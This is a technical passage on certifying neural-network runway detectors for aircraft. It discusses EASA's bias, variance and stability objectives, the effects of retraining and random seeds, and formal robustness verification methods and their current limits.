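|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9 of 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the variance consists entirely of the one detector that found the runway. It lowers the error from 1 to 0.9.

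If acceptance depends on variance alone, a change that increases error can count as an improvement. Suppose ten detectors are tested on 1,000 images of a runway. In 60 images one of the ten misses the runway, in another 40 nine miss it, and in the rest all ten find it. The average bias is 4%, the average variance is 1%, and the error is 4.2%. The developer then changes the training so that all ten detectors miss the runway in those 40 images. Variance falls to 0.6%, but error rises to 4.6%.

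*Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions* (James, 2003) distinguishes variance, which is how much the predictions differ, from the variance effect, which is how much the error changes because they differ. The two are equal under squared error, but not in general. In one example, two classifiers choose the same wrong class half the time. The first makes most of its remaining choices in favour of the most likely class, and the second in favour of the least likely. Both have a variance of 0.5, but the variance effect is −0.01 for the first and +0.11 for the second. Similarly, a runway detector can hit, miss, or draw a box around the wrong strip of tarmac, and disagreement involving a wrong box does more harm than disagreement between a hit and a miss.

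On real data, variance and the variance effect usually rise and fall together. James found a median correlation of 81% between them across six data sets, so high variance is a reasonable warning sign, though not proof of a problem on any particular image. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) restates James and Hastie's version of the variance effect, which works for any measure of error, including 1 − IoU. The developer finds the box with the lowest average error against all the retrained detectors' boxes. The variance effect is the detectors' average error minus the error of that central box.

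Other statisticians define bias and variance for hits and misses differently. James applied four sets of definitions to simulated data with 26 classes. These are the results, in per cent, for a linear classifier and a decision tree:

| Definitions | Linear: bias | Linear: variance | Tree: bias | Tree: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James | 1.6 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 25.1 |
| Kohavi and Wolpert | 2.5 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 16.8 |
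| Dietterich and Kong | 21.5 | 3.3 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| Breiman | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.8 |

The linear classifier suits these data exactly, so its bias should be zero. Dietterich and Kong's definition gives a bias of 21.5%, mainly because it ignores noise, which alone causes an error of 23.1%. The tree has higher variance than the linear classifier under three of the definitions and lower variance under the fourth. A requirement such as "variance below 5%" therefore has no fixed meaning until the applicant names the definition.

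Kohavi and Wolpert's version is close to ordinary squared error, with a miss counted as 1 and a hit as 0. For the image that nine of ten detectors miss, it gives a squared bias of 0.81 and a variance of 0.09, which add up to the error of 0.9. As in Domingos's version, when one detector in ten begins to find a runway that all ten used to miss, variance rises even though error falls.

### Objectives LM-07-SL and LM-08

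LM-07-SL (SL stands for supervised learning) concerns the choice of model family. EASA expects applicants to estimate the family's bias and variance on the validation data, the images that developers hold back for tuning. It suggests choosing a family complex enough to keep bias low but not so complex that variance is high. Applicants may choose a simpler model with more bias if it still meets its performance requirements.

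For LM-08, which concerns the selected model, EASA says to measure bias as the mean of the in-sample error (the error on the training data) and variance as the statistical variance of that error. These measures differ from the usual meanings of the terms. In the lecture notes *Bias-Variance Analysis*, variance is the spread of predictions for one input over different draws of training data, then averaged over inputs. The bias term is the squared distance between the average prediction and the best possible one.

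EASA's wording allows two interpretations. The phrase "for the selected model" suggests that the applicant takes one detector and calculates the mean and variance of its error across the training images. If the error $e$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, its mean is the miss rate $p$. Since $e^2=e$, the variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[e^2]-(\mathbb{E}[e])^2=p-p^2=p(1-p)$$

A miss rate of 5% always gives a variance of 0.0475, so a limit on variance adds nothing to a limit on the miss rate. Variance is more useful for corner errors measured in pixels. An average error of one pixel could come from errors that are all close to one pixel or from a few very large ones, and the variance across images distinguishes these cases. But it doesn't measure how the results would differ in another training run.

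EASA's notation supports the other interpretation, in which the variance is calculated across several trained detectors. Under LM-04, the objective on generalisation bounds, in-sample error depends on a model, a training set and a metric, so one trained detector has a single value. The applicant would therefore retrain on resampled data, calculate each detector's in-sample error, and report the mean and variance.

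This version does involve retraining, but it can still hide nearly all the disagreement between detectors. Suppose ten of them each miss 50 of the same 1,000 images:

| | All miss the same 50 | No two miss the same image |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error rate (LM-08 bias) | 5% | 5% |
| Variance of the error rate (LM-08 variance) | 0 | 0 |
| Average bias (Domingos) | 5% | 0 |
| Average variance (Domingos) | 0 | 5% |

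A majority vote of the ten trained models would find every runway in the right-hand column, but no more than any single model in the left-hand column, although the figures under LM-08 are the same for both. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) gives a similar example using successive frames instead of successive trainings. A detector finds three of four people in each of two images taken 0.03 seconds apart, but misses a different person each time.

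Another problem with using training error is that a network that memorises its training images has almost no training error in any run, so its bias and variance under LM-08 are close to zero however badly it performs on other images. Klokta, Averyanova and Znakovska (2026), in *Analysis of YOLO neural network overfitting on precision of object detection*, deliberately encouraged a runway debris detector to memorise its training images. They cut the training data to 300 images, switched off the usual protections against memorising and trained for up to 1,000 passes. The box loss, a measure of how badly the boxes fit, fell to about 0.2 on the training images and stayed near 0.6 on the validation images. Average precision was still 0.98, so it can also look good when the gap between training and validation loss is large.

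EASA checks for such gaps under LM-14. Its scheme makes more sense if "bias" means underfitting, since a low training error and a small generalisation gap together imply a low error in operation. But on that reading, neither objective measures whether a retrained detector would behave like the one under test. To cover this, an applicant can evaluate detectors from several training runs on images that none of them trained on, and report the bias and variance for each image alongside the figures needed for LM-08.

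### Estimating both from repeated trainings

EASA suggests several ways to estimate bias and variance under LM-07-SL, including k-fold sampling and the bootstrap. In k-fold sampling, the developer divides the training data into $k$ parts and trains $k$ detectors, each on all but one part. With ten parts, any two detectors share eight ninths of their training images, so they probably differ less than detectors trained on separate samples would. The bootstrap draws as many images as the original set contains, with replacement, so some images appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. For runways, the developer should draw whole airports instead of single images, because pictures of the same runway are very similar.

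The simplest method is to keep the data fixed and change only the random seed. This captures only part of the variance, which for a prediction $y$ and training set $D$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid D)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid D]\big)$$

The first term is the effect of the seed and the second is the effect of the data. To separate them, a developer might draw five training sets and use three seeds on each, for 15 trainings in total. If each training of a large detector occupies eight processors for two days, all 15 take 240 processor-days. Small detectors need much less computation, and Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven for one experiment on LARD 2.0.

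Using few runs also distorts the estimates. The average of $N$ runs differs by chance from the true average, which inflates the estimated squared bias by $V/N$. Dividing the sum of squares by $N$ instead of $N-1$ makes the variance too small by the same amount. Process A above has a corrected squared bias of 0.98 and a corrected variance of 0.10. Process B has a corrected variance of 1.35 and a corrected squared bias of −0.27, which is impossible, so five runs are too few for a reliable estimate. Kohavi and Wolpert reported a related problem for hits and misses in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, where simple estimates based on frequencies were also biased. James used 100 training sets for some classifiers and needed 1,000 for others, far more than is practical for a large detector.

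Published figures for detectors mostly come from three to five seeds. *Order Matters* (2026) trained four detectors three times each on COCO, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, and found standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 points of average precision. *NIF* (2026) trained two detectors of objects in aerial images with four seeds and found standard deviations below 0.03 points of mAP50:95 for both. These spreads are very small, but three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, a measured value of 0.15 is compatible with a true value from 0.08 to 0.94.

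The spread can be much larger when training data are scarce. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a pretrained vision-language model to new detection tasks using only a few examples. Over three seeds, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score. On one data set the three scores were 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2. A developer who adapts a large pretrained model with a few dozen real landing images could see a similar spread.

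Detectors with similar overall scores can still disagree about individual objects. In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), five versions of a street-scene detector had an average mAP of 51.46 with a standard deviation of 0.82. Combining them raised mAP to 54.29, which would not have happened if they had all made the same errors.

### Matching boxes across detectors

To combine those five models, the researchers averaged the maps that each network calculates over the whole image, then extracted boxes from the result. Most detectors output only a list of boxes, without showing which boxes in different lists correspond. Averaging the first box in each list can therefore mix boxes for different objects. If some detectors rank the left of two parallel runways first and others the right, the average box lies on the grass between them.

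When the images have labels, the developer can match each detector's boxes to the true ones. Domingos's decomposition then applies to the detectors' hits and misses on each true runway, and the squared-error version applies to the coordinates from the detectors that found it. The two results should be read together, because if a badly placed box gets worse and its IoU drops below the matching threshold, its coordinates are left out of the average and the coordinate variance improves.

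The matching threshold also affects the variance of hits and misses. The earlier 3-pixel shift at 6 kilometres is a hit at a threshold of 0.5 and a miss at 0.7. If half the retrained detectors shift the box that far and the others place it exactly, the variance is zero at the lower threshold and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at the higher one.

False boxes have no label to match, so the developer has to group those that overlap across detectors and count the detectors in each group. If all ten detectors produce a false box, the cause is probably systematic, such as a taxiway that resembles a runway. If only one does, the cause is more likely that detector's training run.

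### Stability of the learning algorithm

Repeated training also provides the evidence for LM-11, the objective on the learning algorithm's stability. EASA lists these possible sources of instability: replaced data points, added noise, labelling errors, random initial weights, the optimisation method and the tuning of settings.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, gave the best-known formal definition. Let $A_S$ be the model that an algorithm produces from a training set $S$, and $A_{S\setminus i}$ the model it produces when example $i$ is left out. The algorithm has uniform stability $\beta$ if

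$$\big|\ell(A_S,z)-\ell(A_{S\setminus i},z)\big|\le\beta$$

for every training set $S$ of a given size, every omitted example $i$ and every test example $z$, where $\ell$ is the error. They proved that the generalisation gap is small when $\beta$ shrinks about as fast as one over the number of training examples.

This condition is too strict for hits and misses. The error on an image is either 0 or 1, so if leaving out one training image ever turns a single hit into a miss, $\beta$ is 1. Pixel errors allow values in between, but the condition still covers the worst image in the worst training set, which no experiment can find with certainty. Random seeds complicate this further, because the same training set can produce different models.

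The definition suggests a practical experiment in which the developer leaves out one airport, retrains, and measures how far the corners move in test images. The developer has to compare that movement with the movement caused by changing the seed alone. Fixing the seed doesn't remove this effect, because leaving out some images usually changes the contents of every later batch. Suppose seeds alone move a corner with a standard deviation of 0.8 pixels. With five runs on the full data and five without the airport, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.5 pixels. Detecting a real shift of 0.3 pixels would take more than 50 runs of each kind. Pooling many test images can reveal smaller shifts, but only as an average across those images.

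Experiments with labelling errors need errors of a realistic size. In *Towards certification*, Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024), from Airbus and Spanish universities, describe a method that could supply them. They attach a measurement uncertainty to each data point and draw several replicas within that range. Their main example is a network that predicts structural failure from the loads on a fuselage, and they use the replicas to enlarge its training data. The developer of a runway detector could instead train a separate detector on each set of replicas and see how much the predictions change.

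The replicas should move each runway's corners once and apply the same movement to all its images. If the surveyed position of a runway corner is 3 metres off, the label is wrong in the same direction in every picture from that source, by about 2 pixels at 3 kilometres and 6 pixels at 1 kilometre. Drawing a separate error for every image would understate the effect on the detector, because independent errors would largely cancel during training, while a shared error doesn't.

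### Equal scores and different behaviour

Models from repeated training runs may have similar test scores but perform differently in other conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and co-authors trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers scored almost equally on ordinary test images but differed much more on distorted ones. D'Amour and co-authors called this underspecification, meaning that the training data and test score don't determine which of many equally good models training will produce. Some of those models rely on features that fail in other conditions.

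Recent results for detectors are consistent with this account but do not establish how large the effect is for runways. *Order Matters* and *NIF* found very stable scores, but on test images from the same benchmarks as the training images. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* improved results by combining models, which shows that the models disagreed even on familiar kinds of street scenes. For a runway detector, the useful experiment is to test the retrained versions separately at dusk, in haze, at long range and with another camera. If their miss rates are similar in daylight but range from 5% to 15% in haze, performance in haze depends largely on chance differences between training runs.

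A developer who finds that performance varies with the random seed will want to keep the best version. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) tried up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images. The overall variance was modest, but seeds that did much better or worse than average were easy to find. Choosing a good seed is legitimate, since the aircraft carries only one detector, but the score used to choose it tends to overstate how well that detector will perform.

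Suppose ten detectors all have a true miss rate of 5% and their misses fall on unrelated images. On 1,000 test images, the best of the ten will show a miss rate of about 3.9% on average, purely by luck. On a fresh set, its miss rate would average 5%. The developer therefore needs one set of images for choosing a seed and another for the final test. EASA similarly warns that changing the data or the training after a test can invalidate the test set.

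If the developer records the seed, the software and the hardware settings, another engineer may be able to recreate the same detector exactly. This reproducibility is useful for an audit, but it does not show that training is stable, because an outlier seed is as easy to reproduce as a typical one. Testing stability requires repeating the training with different seeds.

### Does a larger network vary more?

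Under LM-07-SL, EASA advises limiting complexity to avoid high variance, an idea with a long history. In 1992, Geman and colleagues regarded variance as a serious obstacle for flexible models and judged the feedforward networks of the time largely inadequate for hard problems in machine perception. Networks many times larger have since become the standard tools for those problems. The classical argument still holds for small models, but not for models with many more parameters than those it was developed for.

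Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has $p$ weights and learns from $n$ examples with unrelated, normally distributed inputs and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. While $p$ is smaller than $n-1$, noise in the labels causes a prediction variance of $\sigma^2p/(n-p-1)$, which grows rapidly as $p$ approaches $n$. When $p$ is larger than $n+1$, many sets of weights fit the data exactly. If the algorithm picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, the variance becomes $\sigma^2n/(p-n-1)$, which falls as the model grows. For 100 examples and $\sigma^2=1$, the results are:

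| Weights | Variance caused by label noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

The model with 1,000 weights is as insensitive to label noise as the one with 10. It makes other errors because 100 examples can't determine 1,000 unrelated weights. A model with about 100 weights has just enough of them to fit every noisy label, and there is almost only one way to set them to do it, so small changes in the labels cause very large changes in the weights.

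Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that a neural network's test error could rise to a peak when the network was just large enough to fit all its training data, then fall again as the network grew. In 2020 Yang and colleagues measured bias and variance separately in image classifiers of increasing width, and found that bias fell steadily while variance rose and then fell.

The results for large detectors are also evidence against a simple limit on model size. One of the detectors in *Order Matters* has 47.6 million weights, about 400 for each of the roughly 118,000 training images in COCO, yet its average precision varied by only 0.12 points across three seeds. EASA remarks that regularisation (penalties and other devices that discourage memorising) may be unnecessary when data greatly outnumber parameters, but detectors seldom have that much data. Even YOLOv5-nano has nearly two million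 weights, while LARD's training set has about 12,000 images. However, a detector learns about many locations from each image, so the ratio of weights to images can't show which side of the peak it is on.

Other measures of complexity are no more dependable. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report that Airbus Protect and two partners wrote for the agency, lists unsuitable model complexity among the common mistakes in development. It also warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation. An applicant who chose the simpler model by one of these measures could therefore choose the one that generalises worse.

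Small networks also fit on an airborne computer and, as EASA notes, are usually easier to train and explain. But a small network doesn't automatically have low variance. The debris detector that Klokta and colleagues trained on 300 images shows how badly a compact model can overfit when data are few and the usual protections against overfitting are disabled. The direct way to test variance under LM-07-SL is to train networks of several sizes, with several seeds each, and compare how often they disagree on the same held-out runways.

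## Stability under small changes to the image

Once the developer has frozen the detector's weights, only the image can vary. Two pictures of a runway taken a twentieth of a second apart differ, even from a parked aircraft, because the sensor adds noise, the exposure shifts and the airframe shakes. A stable detector draws nearly the same bounding box around the runway in both.

### The formal statement

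Let $x$ be an image, $f(x)$ the detector's output for it, and $\Omega(x)$ the set of images that a given kind and size of perturbation can turn it into. The detector is stable at $x$ if

$$d\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)\le\delta\quad\text{for every }x'\in\Omega(x)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two outputs and $\delta$ is the tolerance. For a box, $d$ could be the largest movement of any edge, in pixels. For noise, $\Omega(x)$ usually contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most $\varepsilon$.

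*Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) gives each output its own lower limit $l(x)$ and upper limit $u(x)$, and the output must stay between them for all inputs within 5% of $x$. The limits need not be symmetrical, so they could allow a runway box to grow by more than it may shrink.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical criterion for a real aviation model, a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off on a scale from 0 (the empty helicopter) to 1 (the maximum permitted weight). For all inputs in the permitted range, the output must change by less than 0.001 when every input shifts by the smallest step the computer can represent. This shift represents rounding error, which is far smaller than the noise of a real sensor.

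In LM-12, EASA gives sensor noise as its example of a small change and expects the tests to include unusual cases and cases at the limits of the ODD. Under LM-16, the applicant must also confirm that the tests covered the whole ODD. Neither objective specifies how far the output may move, and neither does IMP-09, the counterpart of LM-12 for the aircraft's computer. The tolerance therefore has to come from the levels set under LM-02.

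The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, and Part 3, a draft from December 2025, covers statistical methods. Part 3 defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input" (ISO/IEC, 2025). Taken literally, this definition allows no change in the output. That can work for a class label, but the edges of a bounding box are continuous numbers and nearly always move a little.

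The draft is more demanding than LM-12 in other ways. Developers must set and justify thresholds, evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold, and test meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as single ones. But the draft lets a developer who has set no threshold at the start choose one later, in light of the model's baseline performance, whereas LM-02 requires the levels to be set before training.

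A usable stability claim needs numbers for the size of the perturbation, the tolerance on the output, and the share of images on which the tolerance holds. An applicant could claim, for example, that on 99% of images in the ODD, no edge of the box moves by more than 1 pixel when no pixel changes by more than 2 grey levels. Without a stated perturbation size, the applicant can pick one too faint to matter. Without a tolerance, any movement is acceptable, and without a share, a single stable image would support the claim. The required share depends on the safety case.

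### Stable and correct outputs

The definition of stability compares the detector's output only with its own output for the original image, not with the true box. A detector that never finds a runway is therefore perfectly stable, because its output is always empty. A detector that mistakenly draws the same box around the same taxiway however the light changes is also perfectly stable.

A developer can test accuracy and stability separately and still know how inaccurate a perturbed prediction can be. This works because 1 − IoU satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that its value for two boxes is never more than the sum of its values for each of them with a third box. If the original prediction has an IoU of at least $a$ with the true box, and the perturbed prediction has an IoU of at least $b$ with the original one, then the perturbed prediction has an IoU of at least $a+b-1$ with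 the true box. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, this lower bound is 0.8.

Other researchers build correctness into the definition of stability. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) calls a detector stable at an image if its highest-scoring box keeps an IoU of at least $t$ with the true box under every perturbation in the set. With $t$ at 0.5, a detector passes if its IoU falls from 0.95 to 0.55 but fails if it falls from 0.51 to 0.49. This is a sensible rule for guidance, which depends on the runway's true position. But a low score may mean either that the detector is sensitive to the perturbations or that it was already inaccurate without them.

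### Testing by sampling

The obvious way to measure stability is to perturb test images and measure how far the detector's bounding boxes move. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel. A contrast change scales each pixel's difference from a mean value. Noise alters every pixel separately, and motion blur mixes neighbouring pixels along one direction. These tests work on any detector, at full resolution and on the aircraft's own computer.

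A single number controls a brightness change, so testing a few dozen values covers the range closely, although a failure could lie between two of them. Noise is much harder to cover because a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, all of which can change independently. Suppose an edge of a bounding box responds equally strongly to each value, with increases in some values moving it left and increases in others moving it right. Under random noise, these movements mostly cancel. If each value changes by a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the worst possible pattern moves the edge $\sqrt{3n}$ times as far as a typical random one, where $n$ is the number of values. That factor is 768 for this image, so a developer could run thousands of random tests without coming near the worst case.

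Random sampling is a fair way to test stability under ordinary sensor noise, provided the simulated noise resembles the camera's. Such noise is itself largely random, and the chance that it produces the worst pattern is negligible. Sampling is a poor test if the noise has structure, such as faint stripes from the electronics, or if somebody might tamper with the image. It also cannot establish that a system is stable under every small change.

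A directed search is better than random sampling at finding bad images. The developer calculates which pixel changes would move the box furthest, makes them, and repeats. The search can refute the claim by finding a bad image, but it can't prove the claim because it may miss one.

### Interval bound propagation

A proof covers all the perturbed images at once. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range and carries the ranges through to the output. Here is a toy network with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose output $y$ is the position of a box's left edge:

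$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad y=10h_1-10h_2$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, called a ReLU, is a standard component of neural networks. With $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.4$, the edge is at 8. Now let each pixel change by up to 0.1:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| $h_1$ | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 |
| $h_2$ | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
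| $y$ | 8 − 4 = 4 | 12 − 0 = 12 |

The edge can't move by more than 4 pixels under any of the infinitely many perturbations. This bound is correct but loose, because reaching 4 would require $x_1$ to be 0.5 in $h_1$ and 0.7 in $h_2$ at the same time. Since $x_1$ is never smaller than $x_2$ here, the formula simplifies to $y=20x_2$ and the edge stays between 6 and 10. If the tolerance is 3 pixels, the network is stable, but interval propagation fails to prove it.

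CROWN reduces this looseness by carrying formulas through the network instead of ranges, so that terms can cancel. On the toy network, it gives the exact range, 6 to 10. When a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, CROWN bounds the ReLU between two straight lines, which brings back some looseness.

The other remedy is to split the problem into cases. If we halve the range of each pixel and treat the four combinations separately, interval propagation gives 5 to 9 for two of them and 7 to 11 for the other two. Both ranges lie within 3 pixels of 8, which completes the proof. With 196,608 inputs there are far too many combinations to check, so verifiers usually split on whether individual ReLUs are on or off. The number of cases can still double with each split. A verifier therefore either proves the claim, refutes it with a counterexample, or runs out of time.

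### From box edges to IoU

These methods give a range for each edge of the box, but the tolerance may be a limit on IoU. Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, developed a method for this case, later called VerifIoU. It takes the range of each edge from an existing verifier and calculates the lowest IoU with the true box that those ranges allow.

At 1 kilometre, the runway box is 90 pixels wide and 80 tall. If the verifier has shown that every predicted edge stays within 4 pixels of the true one, applying interval arithmetic to each operation in the IoU formula gives bounds of 0.60 and 1.22 on the IoU. The upper bound is impossible because IoU cannot exceed 1. The lower bound is too pessimistic because the calculation combines the smallest overlap with the largest predicted box, and no single box has both.

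Cohen and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that IoU rises whenever an edge moves towards its true position. The lowest value must therefore occur with every edge at one end of its range, which leaves 16 boxes to check. The worst of them has all four edges 4 pixels too far in, which gives an IoU of 0.82. A developer who sets a minimum IoU of 0.7 could prove stability with this exact bound but not with the simple one.

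They tested the method on a small network with three convolutional layers that outputs only four coordinates. It always returns exactly one box, so it can't miss a runway or find two. The 40 test images were synthetic LARD views of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, 0.6 to 2 kilometres from the runway, reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. With CROWN as the first step and a minimum IoU of 0.5, they proved these shares of boxes stable:

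| Perturbation | Size | Simple bound (%) | Exact bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 25.0 | 97.2 |
| Noise | 0.0008 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8 | 94.4 |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1 | 82.5 |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4 | 38.1 |

The exact bound clearly helps, since plain interval propagation in its place could not prove a single box stable, and it takes very little time compared with the first step. But the perturbations are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as these sizes suggest, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one grey level on a scale of 0 to 255. An 8-bit camera makes larger errors just by rounding to whole levels.

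The guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 for a distant image in a simulated approach with a brightness change of 0.002, and Cohen and colleagues concluded that the network is unstable far from the runway. That may be right, but CROWN's bounds could also be loose there, and a low guarantee doesn't show that any brightness change in the tested range produces a low IoU. The same movement of the box also lowers IoU more at a distance, because the box is smaller. At 6 kilometres the example runway's box is 15 by 35 pixels, and 4-pixel ranges guarantee an IoU of only 0.36, compared with 0.82 at 1 kilometre.

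They also sketched how to combine the detector with a corner finder that other researchers had verified. All the boxes stayed stable under noise up to 0.0002, but the corner finder was proven stable on all images only up to 0.00000001, so the pair gets the smaller figure. This rule, which they call naive, may be too generous, because when the box moves, the crop moves with it, and the corner finder receives an image that its proof may not have covered.

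### Proofs for real detectors

Most detectors are more complicated than a network with four outputs. They start from a fixed grid of reference boxes, called anchors, and predict an offset and a confidence score for each. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado et al., 2026) extended the method to these detectors, for images with a single object. Since noise in the scores can change which box ranks first, the extended method checks every box that could have the highest score.

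They also work directly with the box's centre and width. Suppose the centre of a 90-pixel-wide box can move by 2 pixels and its width can change by 4. Each edge can then move by up to 4 pixels, so a verifier that treats the edges separately has to allow for a box only 82 pixels wide, although the width never falls below 86. Using the centre and width made the IoU bounds more than 50% tighter, but the overall results were similar to those with the older bounds because the tighter ones take longer to calculate.

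Brückner and colleagues trained two well-known types of detector, SSD and YOLOv3-tiny, on LARD, with 11.3 and 8.7 million parameters. They replaced one kind of layer with another that is easier to verify. For each detector they picked 50 images on which it was correct. These are some of the results at 128 by 128 pixels:

| Detector | Perturbation | Size | Proved | Refuted | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
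| SSD | Brightness | 0.01 | 48 | 2 | 29 |
| SSD | Brightness | 0.1 | 40 | 10 | 731 |
| SSD | Brightness | 0.3 | 9 | 41 | 458 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | Brightness | 0.1 | 50 | 0 | 191 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | Brightness | 0.3 | 42 | 8 | 381 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | Contrast | 0.3 | 43 | 7 | 350 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | Motion blur | 0.3 | 50 | 0 | 75 |

The verifier settled every case in the table. A brightness change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, which is large enough to be relevant to a real camera. SSD failed on two images after a change of only 2 or 3 levels, and random testing at coarse steps could have missed these failures. However, the main experiments don't include pixel noise. Brightness, contrast and blur at a fixed angle each have only one number to vary, so they produce a vastly smaller set of possible images than pixel noise does.

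A version of YOLOv3-tiny trained at 64 by 64 pixels was more stable than the 128-pixel version but much less accurate. It passed all 50 cases at a brightness change of 0.3, while the 128-pixel version passed 42. Part of the difference may come from the selection of images, since a weak detector is correct mainly on easy ones.

### Airbus's object classifier

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, applied a different verifier, Marabou, to a prototype network from Airbus. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and classifies a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image of something on or near the runway as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. Cameras on Airbus test flights took the images. Of 1,342 test images, the study examined only the 1,145 (85.3%) that the network classified correctly. Here stability means that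 the class doesn't change, so no tolerance is needed.

For brightness, an extra input to the network shifts all pixels together and varies within limits. Letting the individual pixels vary as well covers brightness and noise at the same time. Contrast multiplies the pixel values, and Marabou handles only linear operations, so contrast required a separate network for each image and could not be combined with noise.

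Larger perturbations include smaller ones, so many queries could be settled without running the verifier. If the class stays the same under every change up to 0.3, it also stays the same under every change up to 0.2, and a counterexample at 0.2 is still one at 0.3. Each image had a grid of five noise levels and six brightness levels. Tracing only the boundary between stable and unstable combinations avoided 59% of the verifier runs for noise and brightness, and a binary search avoided 62% of those for contrast.

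| Perturbation | Size | Proved (%) | Refuted (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 97.8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 87.3 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.1 | 96.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.9 | 21.0 | 78.7 | 0.3 |
| Noise | 0.05 | 21.4 | 29.6 | 49.0 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1.3 | 75.6 | 23.2 |

The brightness and noise figures leave out 48 images whose analysis exceeded the time limit. Counting these as undecided would lower the brightness figure from 97.8% to 93.7%. The study also skipped images that the network got wrong, so its 96.3% for small contrast changes means the network is both right and provably stable on 82% of all test images.

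Most brightness and contrast queries took a few minutes or less. Noise queries took longer. At 0.05, finding a counterexample took 51 seconds on average and a proof took 315 seconds, while at 0.1 a proof took about half an hour. Elboher and colleagues let each query run for up to 6.25 hours, but almost half of the noise queries at 0.05 remained undecided.

They conclude that the classifier is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast, and find this reassuring because lighting is harder to predict than sensor noise. The comparison is less informative than it seems, because the patterns that noise of 0.1 allows include a brightness shift of 0.1 and a contrast change of 0.1. No network could therefore have scored better on noise than on the other two at the same size. A fairer comparison would test each perturbation at the sizes it reaches in service.

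### The limits of proof in 2026

Verification tools compete every year on a common set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how 13 tools performed on 3,373 tasks in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

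| Task | Input values | Parameters | Settled by the best tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 100 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 5,376 | up to 7.4 million | 99 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | up to 3.8 million | 80 |
| Classifying larger photographs (TinyImageNet) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 89 |

These shares show what a verifier can handle in a minute or two. They are not the shares of images that are stable, because "settled" includes refuted claims and the organisers of some tasks had removed the easy cases. A detector that takes colour images of 640 by 640 pixels has 1.2 million input values, over a hundred times as many as the last network in the table.

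Some of the competition's networks were much larger, but they had few tasks. One image classifier had 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs but only 18 tasks, some of which allowed just one pixel to change. Collins Aerospace supplied a network with 1.2 million inputs and six tasks. The YOLO detector in the main track took images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its tasks required only that at least one box still predict the right object with enough confidence, wherever that box was. The vision transformers, a newer type of network, had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

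Shrinking the camera image to a size that verifiers can handle would remove most of the information. At 3 kilometres, the near end of the example runway is 30 pixels wide in a 4,000-pixel image but only one pixel wide in a 128-pixel image. Brückner and colleagues add that newer YOLO versions use components, such as attention layers and anchor-free heads, that remain very difficult to verify.

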